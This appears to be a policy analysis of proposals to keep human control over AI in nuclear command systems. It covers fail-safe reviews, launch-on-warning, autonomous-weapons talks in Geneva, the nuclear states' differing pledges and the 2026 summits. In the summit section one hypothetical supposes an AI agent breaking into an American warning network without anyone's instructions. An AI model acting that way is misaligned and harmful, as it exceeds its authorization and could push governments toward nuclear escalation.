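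The same reasoning favours having each state audit itself. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to conduct "AI-informed" reviews of its safeguards. Inspectors with security clearances could examine systems that foreigners will never see, and their findings could prevent accidents even if kept secret. The inspectors would need money and independence. Liang reported that the Senate's draft bill would have the Pentagon's testing office check that autonomous and AI systems work against adaptive adversaries, and would create a record of failures and near misses. But the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office by two-thirds.

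### More time to decide

Because none of these measures guarantees that a president will see an accurate picture, Kimball also wants to reduce the need to act on it quickly. He asks nuclear-armed states to move away from "prompt retaliatory" counterattack, which means firing back within minutes, usually before the incoming warheads land. If a state planned to wait, it would normally discover a false alarm when nothing exploded, and software that saves two minutes would be much less useful.

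He also wants these states to agree that the "sole purpose" of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. A government that followed this policy would not use them in response to a conventional invasion or a cyberattack, but software could still cause a disaster by mistaking a conventional attack for a nuclear one.

American policy is moving in the opposite direction. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, on developing "rationally employable, limited options" for managing escalation in a war between great powers. A sole-purpose policy might still allow some of these options in response to a limited nuclear strike, but it would rule out threatening to use them first. Supporters of deterrence object that this threat also helps prevent conventional wars, and that allies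 facing a stronger army would feel less safe without it. They also fear that an enemy might risk a first strike if it expected no quick response.

Kimball answers that the search for credible threats never ends and leads states to build more usable weapons and rehearse limited nuclear wars that may not stay limited. He calls deterrence "a scheme for making war less probable by making nuclear war more probable". The historical record can't settle this dispute, because no one knows which wars nuclear threats prevented.

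However, a state could meet one of Kimball's two requests without the other. It could keep the option of using nuclear weapons first but refuse to fire on a warning alone. That would bring much of the AI-related benefit, since the pressure for speed comes mainly from plans for prompt retaliation. It would also be easier for governments to accept than giving up first use.

Another objection is that keeping humans in control could make nuclear threats less credible. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) discuss how AI could make such threats more effective. Kimball says that deterrence depends on others believing in a leader's resolve. An automatic response would remove the doubt about whether the leader would follow through, but it would also carry out the threat after a false alarm. Few governments are likely to think the added credibility is worth that risk,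 but a desperate one could see some advantage in breaking the rule.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

Kimball wants binding international rules that require human oversight of autonomous weapons and strict compliance with international law at all times. He does not ask for a complete ban. Oversight is a looser standard than a human in the loop, because it might only require a person to watch the weapon and be able to stop it.

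In 2024, Klare and Liang added that a weapon should switch itself off if it loses radio contact with its controllers. The association has submitted similar proposals to the UN Secretary-General and to the expert group that discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva. It is particularly concerned that a faulty drone could hit a nuclear command post or missile launcher without anyone ordering the attack, and that the other side could mistake this for the start of a larger one.

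The obvious military objection is jamming. An enemy that blocked the radio link could disable every weapon that followed the rule, and militaries want autonomy partly so that weapons keep working when the link fails. Klare and Liang's condition might be easier to defend if it applied only near an opponent's nuclear forces, where a mistake would be most dangerous, but they did not limit it in that way.

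The US government largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The Senate committee's draft follows the same approach, urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies but requiring human supervision, a way to stop the weapon and records of how it chose its targets. Russia objects that terms such as "meaningful human control" have no clear definition in international law. That is a fair complaint about the wording, but states would normally negotiate a definition.

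The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In October 2026, 50 states, including France, Germany and Brazil, asked for a mandate to negotiate a binding text during 2027. Edwards reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026) that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of binding rules and about a dozen against.

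The member states met in Geneva from 16 November and finished early on the 21st. They agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted treaty negotiations to start by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the outcome a "significant achievement".

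In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the wording changed through the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which supports a treaty. Supporters began with a plan to negotiate a binding "protocol". To win over Russia and the United States, they accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements", then just "an instrument". By 3:30 in the morning, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone, after Russia reportedly objected to both.

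Either country can still block a binding text in 2028. Even a strong text might do little about the danger that most concerns the association because, as Klare and Liang pointed out, these talks deal mainly with violations of the laws of war on the battlefield. States could agree to supervise all armed drones and still be free to fly them near an opponent's nuclear missiles.

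## What has Kimball asked of the nuclear powers, and what have they done?

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would leave most decisions about nuclear command to the nuclear-armed governments. Several of them had promised human control years before Kimball's 2026 speech. He wants them to work out together what that promise requires and to limit their arsenals. So far they have been much more willing to repeat the promise than to discuss it.

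### The Western promise of 2022

In August 2022, at a review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), the United States, Britain and France jointly pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The 1968 treaty limits the spread of nuclear weapons and obliges its members to pursue disarmament.

The word "informing" extends this pledge beyond the final order. An intelligence summary written by software informs a president's decision, so on a plain reading a person would have to control how it is used. Kimball quotes the wording in an endnote to his speech but does not discuss this wider scope, although it bears directly on his complaint. The pledge is still vague, because the three governments did not explain which actions are critical or how much checking counts as control. An officer who skimmed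 the summary before passing it on could claim to have met the standard.

The US State Department tried to spread the idea in 2023 with its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary guidelines. Kimball notes that the original draft included almost the same sentence on nuclear weapons for all governments to adopt, but the published version omits it. He doesn't say why. He says diplomacy on the declaration has stalled under the second Trump administration, which wants the American military to adopt AI and autonomous weapons faster.

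Similar language appeared again in 2024 at the Seoul summit on responsible military AI, part of the REAIM series that began in The Hague in 2023 and continued in A Coruña in 2026. The Seoul "Blueprint for Action" calls human control over nuclear decisions "especially crucial". The Arms Control Association lists the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan among the blueprint's supporters, but not Russia or China. Kimball thinks the summits have done important work, but that they cover too many subjects to deal properly with nuclear command and lack American, Russian and Chinese support. The United States endorsed the Seoul text under the previous administration, so his complaint about American support fits the present one better.

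### What Biden and Xi agreed

China was the obvious gap in these efforts. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China chose not to continue, according to Liang's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* in Arms Control Today (2026). In July 2024 it cited American arms sales to Taiwan as its reason for ending the talks, according to Davenport's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). A month earlier, The Washington Times (2024) had reported that, according to White House official Tarun Chhabra, China did not accept the American policy restricting AI in nuclear use.

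Yet on 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it prudently. Kimball cites both governments' official summaries of the meeting for these two points. Nuclear talks between their officials were still suspended, so the statement is some evidence that leaders can agree on this subject without such talks.

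The agreed sentence is narrower than the Western pledge because it leaves out "informing". The two presidents also did not define human control or explain how either side would show that it was maintaining that control.

Christopher Ford, who carried out the duties of the State Department's top arms control post in 2020, thinks the Biden–Xi statement dealt only with "low-hanging fruit". In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026) doubts that many leaders would ever hand a launch decision to a computer. Kimball has also come to think the promise achieves little. In 2026 he called the international consensus on human control, which includes the statement, the best so far but still insufficient.

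They differ over what should follow. Ford suspects that AI could help a president who has only a few minutes and a limited set of prepared plans. The president might want to spare some targets and add others, and software could work out the consequences of those changes in time. Kimball would forbid software from choosing those targets. Ford also sees some logic in fully autonomous nuclear warfare once an all-out nuclear war has begun, to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons before they are fired. He admits this would be inconsistent with the 2024 statement but expects nobody would care much by then. Neither president said whether the statement would still apply after the first nuclear strike.

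### Five promises in different words

The association's fact sheet collects statements from the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT. The statements differ most over the information a leader receives before deciding.

| State | What it has promised | Does it cover informing the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions (2026) | Yes |
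| France | Human control of actions critical to informing and executing decisions (2022, recalled in 2026) | Yes |
| United Kingdom | The same joint pledge, plus "human political control" whatever AI its nuclear systems use (2022) | Yes |
| China | Human control over the decision (2024); human control of weapons systems and "ultimate responsibility" (2025) | Not stated |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" in the nuclear field (2026) | Unclear |

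Russia's wording is the loosest. Human judgement can be decisive in a system that also has automatic parts, and Russia may have such a system. Ford describes Perimeter, a Soviet system also called "Dead Hand", which was apparently designed to launch the remaining arsenal if sensors confirmed nuclear strikes on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the General Staff. As far as he knows, Russia still has it in service. A Russian official could argue that people decided in advance when Perimeter should act. That would not satisfy Kimball's proposal, which requires human approval before any action leading to nuclear use.

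Russia has also resisted the terms that other governments would use to tighten the promise. In comments to the United Nations in December 2024, it accepted human control over AI-equipped weapons as an important constraint, but objected that "meaningful human control", "context-appropriate human control and judgement", and even "predictability" and "reliability" were undefined. Kimball uses "meaningful human control" in his speech and "effective human control" in his September editorial without defining either. His proposed ban on connecting warning software to launch authority would be easier to negotiate with Russia, since it describes a physical arrangement and needs no agreement on what "meaningful" means.

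### What the General Assembly requested

Most countries have no nuclear weapons and no seat in talks among the states that do, but they can press those states for answers through the United Nations. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. In the main request, which Kimball quotes in his speech, the resolution urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies under which command systems containing AI remain subject to human control and oversight and do not autonomously initiate decisions on nuclear use.

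The resolution also calls on them to put the principle into practice. This is close to Kimball's demand, although General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding. His proposal for regular reports to a standing expert group builds on the resolution.

A few months later, the United States and Russia both restated the principle in their national reports for the 2026 NPT conference, in the words given in the table. In July 2026 the association still found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to apply and enforce human control. A separate resolution, 80/58, led to informal exchanges on military AI in general, but Kimball considers them inconclusive.

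### A failed conference and a proposed freeze

The NPT conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. Kimball blames the five nuclear-weapon states for much of the weakness of its final draft. He says they methodically removed every passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. They left a call for "constructive dialogue", but the conference could not agree on that text either. Perry World House says the chair had already cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles.

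New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, had expired on 5 February. It had capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep respecting its central limits while the two countries worked out a new agreement, but President Donald Trump refused and said he wanted a better deal that included China.

In July, Kimball called for a five-country freeze on long-range launchers. He argues that it would leave every country able to deter a nuclear attack and would reduce tensions enough to make other talks easier, including talks on AI in nuclear operations.

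The proposal had a large gap because it limited launchers but not warheads. The United States and Russia could both load more warheads onto their existing missiles. In December, Kimball addressed this by adding a pledge not to put extra warheads on existing delivery systems. But the addition makes the freeze harder to verify, because satellites can count silos and bombers far more easily than the warheads inside a missile.

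China would have its own objection, because it has fewer launchers than the United States or Russia and a freeze would lock in that disadvantage. It has traditionally insisted that the other two make deep cuts before it joins arms control. But Kimball's total for China includes silos that don't yet hold missiles. If China were allowed to fill them, it could stay within the limit and still expand its usable force. That might help persuade Beijing, but it would be hard to sell in Washington, where China's buildup is the main complaint.

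### Why Kimball does not want to wait for all five

At the NPT conference, the American delegation claimed to have proposed multilateral talks on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. Its representative, Christopher Yeaw, referred to "detailed proposals" made to Russia, China and the wider group of five nuclear powers. Diplomatic sources told Davenport that they could not confirm that a written proposal existed.

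Kimball calls the offer vague and thinks it could become "a formula for further inaction". Five governments would have to agree despite having forces of very different sizes, different structures and different ideas about when to use them. He does not oppose five-way talks, but he wants the United States to begin separate talks with Russia and with China immediately, because two governments might reach results sooner.

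Three-sided talks are already difficult enough, according to Averre's *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (2026), which describes a collision between three sets of contradictory goals. The record of five-sided talks also supports Kimball. Officials of the five nuclear-weapon states have met infrequently since 2010 in what they call the P5 process, and never at the level of heads of state. Kimball reported on their latest meeting, in the week of 5 October 2026, in Arms Control Today's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). By the time he wrote, none of the five had publicly described what they discussed. France, which chairs the process, had listed four subjects for the year: strategic risks, nuclear material for weapons, the test ban treaty and strategic stability. AI could come under strategic risks, but the French list did not name it.

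Kimball prefers talks between two countries, but any quarrel between them can end the talks. China stopped its talks with Washington over Taiwan, and Washington broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The five-sided meetings of the P5 process have survived both disputes, perhaps because they commit the participants to so little. It would be sensible to keep the process as a place to talk when relations are bad, without expecting it to produce the rules.

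In May 2026, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested another way to combine the formats. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, he proposed that China and the United States build on their 2024 statement by inviting Russia, France and Britain to join it, and by working out between themselves detailed methods for assessing and controlling risks. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on red lines instead. Kimball does not ask for a total ban either, so his two examples could be candidates for those lines. Tsinghua's security studies centre, CISS, sees unofficial meetings of scholars and retired officers as a way to build agreement that official talks could later use.

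### The Washington summit

In his September editorial, Kimball asked Trump and Xi to launch high-level talks on nuclear risk reduction and on rules for using AI in nuclear weapons systems. Xi was due in Washington late that month. Trump had raised "denuclearization" with Xi in Beijing in May and reported a very positive response, but the Chinese foreign minister's statement on the visit did not mention nuclear arms control.

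A week before the visit, a group of American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to judge whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The group, whose dialogue helps inform official discussions, urged both governments to prepare for such cases.

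The summit's outcome came close to Kimball's request but fell short of it. The two governments agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents, hold a further AI dialogue by November, and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

None of the commitments reported from the summit mentions nuclear command. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes both governments' accounts of the AI agreements. The Chinese account includes the general statement that "AI must be kept under human control", which resembles the 2024 sentence but omits its reference to nuclear weapons. The American account describes a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail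 in a speech on 10 November, reported in the Straits Times story *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Speaking about AI in general, he said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement "firmly in command".

The channel could still be useful in a nuclear crisis. Suppose an AI agent broke into an American warning network without instructions from anyone in Beijing. A quick message from China, if Washington believed it, could keep the intrusion from looking like preparation for a strike. But a government that had ordered the intrusion could send the same message, and Lonergan points out that the new arrangements include no verification or enforcement. She prefers to judge them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. By that standard they are worth having.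 They do not settle what software either country may put in its own nuclear command system, which is what Kimball wanted the presidents to discuss.

### Shenzhen

Trump, Xi and Putin met on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific economic summit. Officials had told reporters not to expect a major deal, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). After 80 minutes, the three presidents issued a joint declaration repeating that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

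Liang reports that the declaration did not set out steps for limiting arsenals or managing nuclear risks. Its other main points concerned United Nations reform, oil production and criticism of the International Criminal Court. The subjects he lists from the Chinese readout and Putin's press conference do not include AI. He saw one possible opening in Xi's published remarks, which did not repeat the usual condition that Washington and Moscow make deep cuts first. But that same morning, Trump told Fox News that China wanted to know whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China halted its buildup.

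In the December editorial, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Kimball called the declaration "useful but woefully insufficient" and the meeting a missed opportunity. The three countries, with France and Britain, had already made the same statement about nuclear war in January 2022, when they also expressed a desire for progress towards a world without nuclear weapons. They were also already discussing nuclear matters in the P5 process. He wants the presidents to have senior diplomats draft serious proposals, and he repeated his call for a five-country freeze and for sustained American–Russian talks on a successor to New START.

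The day before the meeting, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) had set a lower standard, under which a commitment by the leaders to start expert dialogues, with clear directives to do so, would count as a significant outcome. The leaders made the commitment in Shenzhen, but the declaration contained no detailed instructions. Kimball's harsher judgement is fair if the new dialogue turns out like the P5 process, but it may prove too harsh if the presidents' involvement gives their officials more authority than they have had since 2010.

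AI could be one of the easier subjects for that dialogue. Perry World House argues that agreements on AI in the nuclear field may have better prospects than other nuclear agreements, because concern about AI has already brought governments together while traditional arms control has stalled. It also argues that an agreement could last even though AI changes quickly, because militaries take years to adopt new technology and rules made now would still apply to the systems they were only beginning to adopt. In July Kimball presented the freeze as a first step that would help talks on AI, but his September request did not depend on a freeze. On Perry World House's reasoning, an understanding about AI might come first and make the freeze easier to negotiate.
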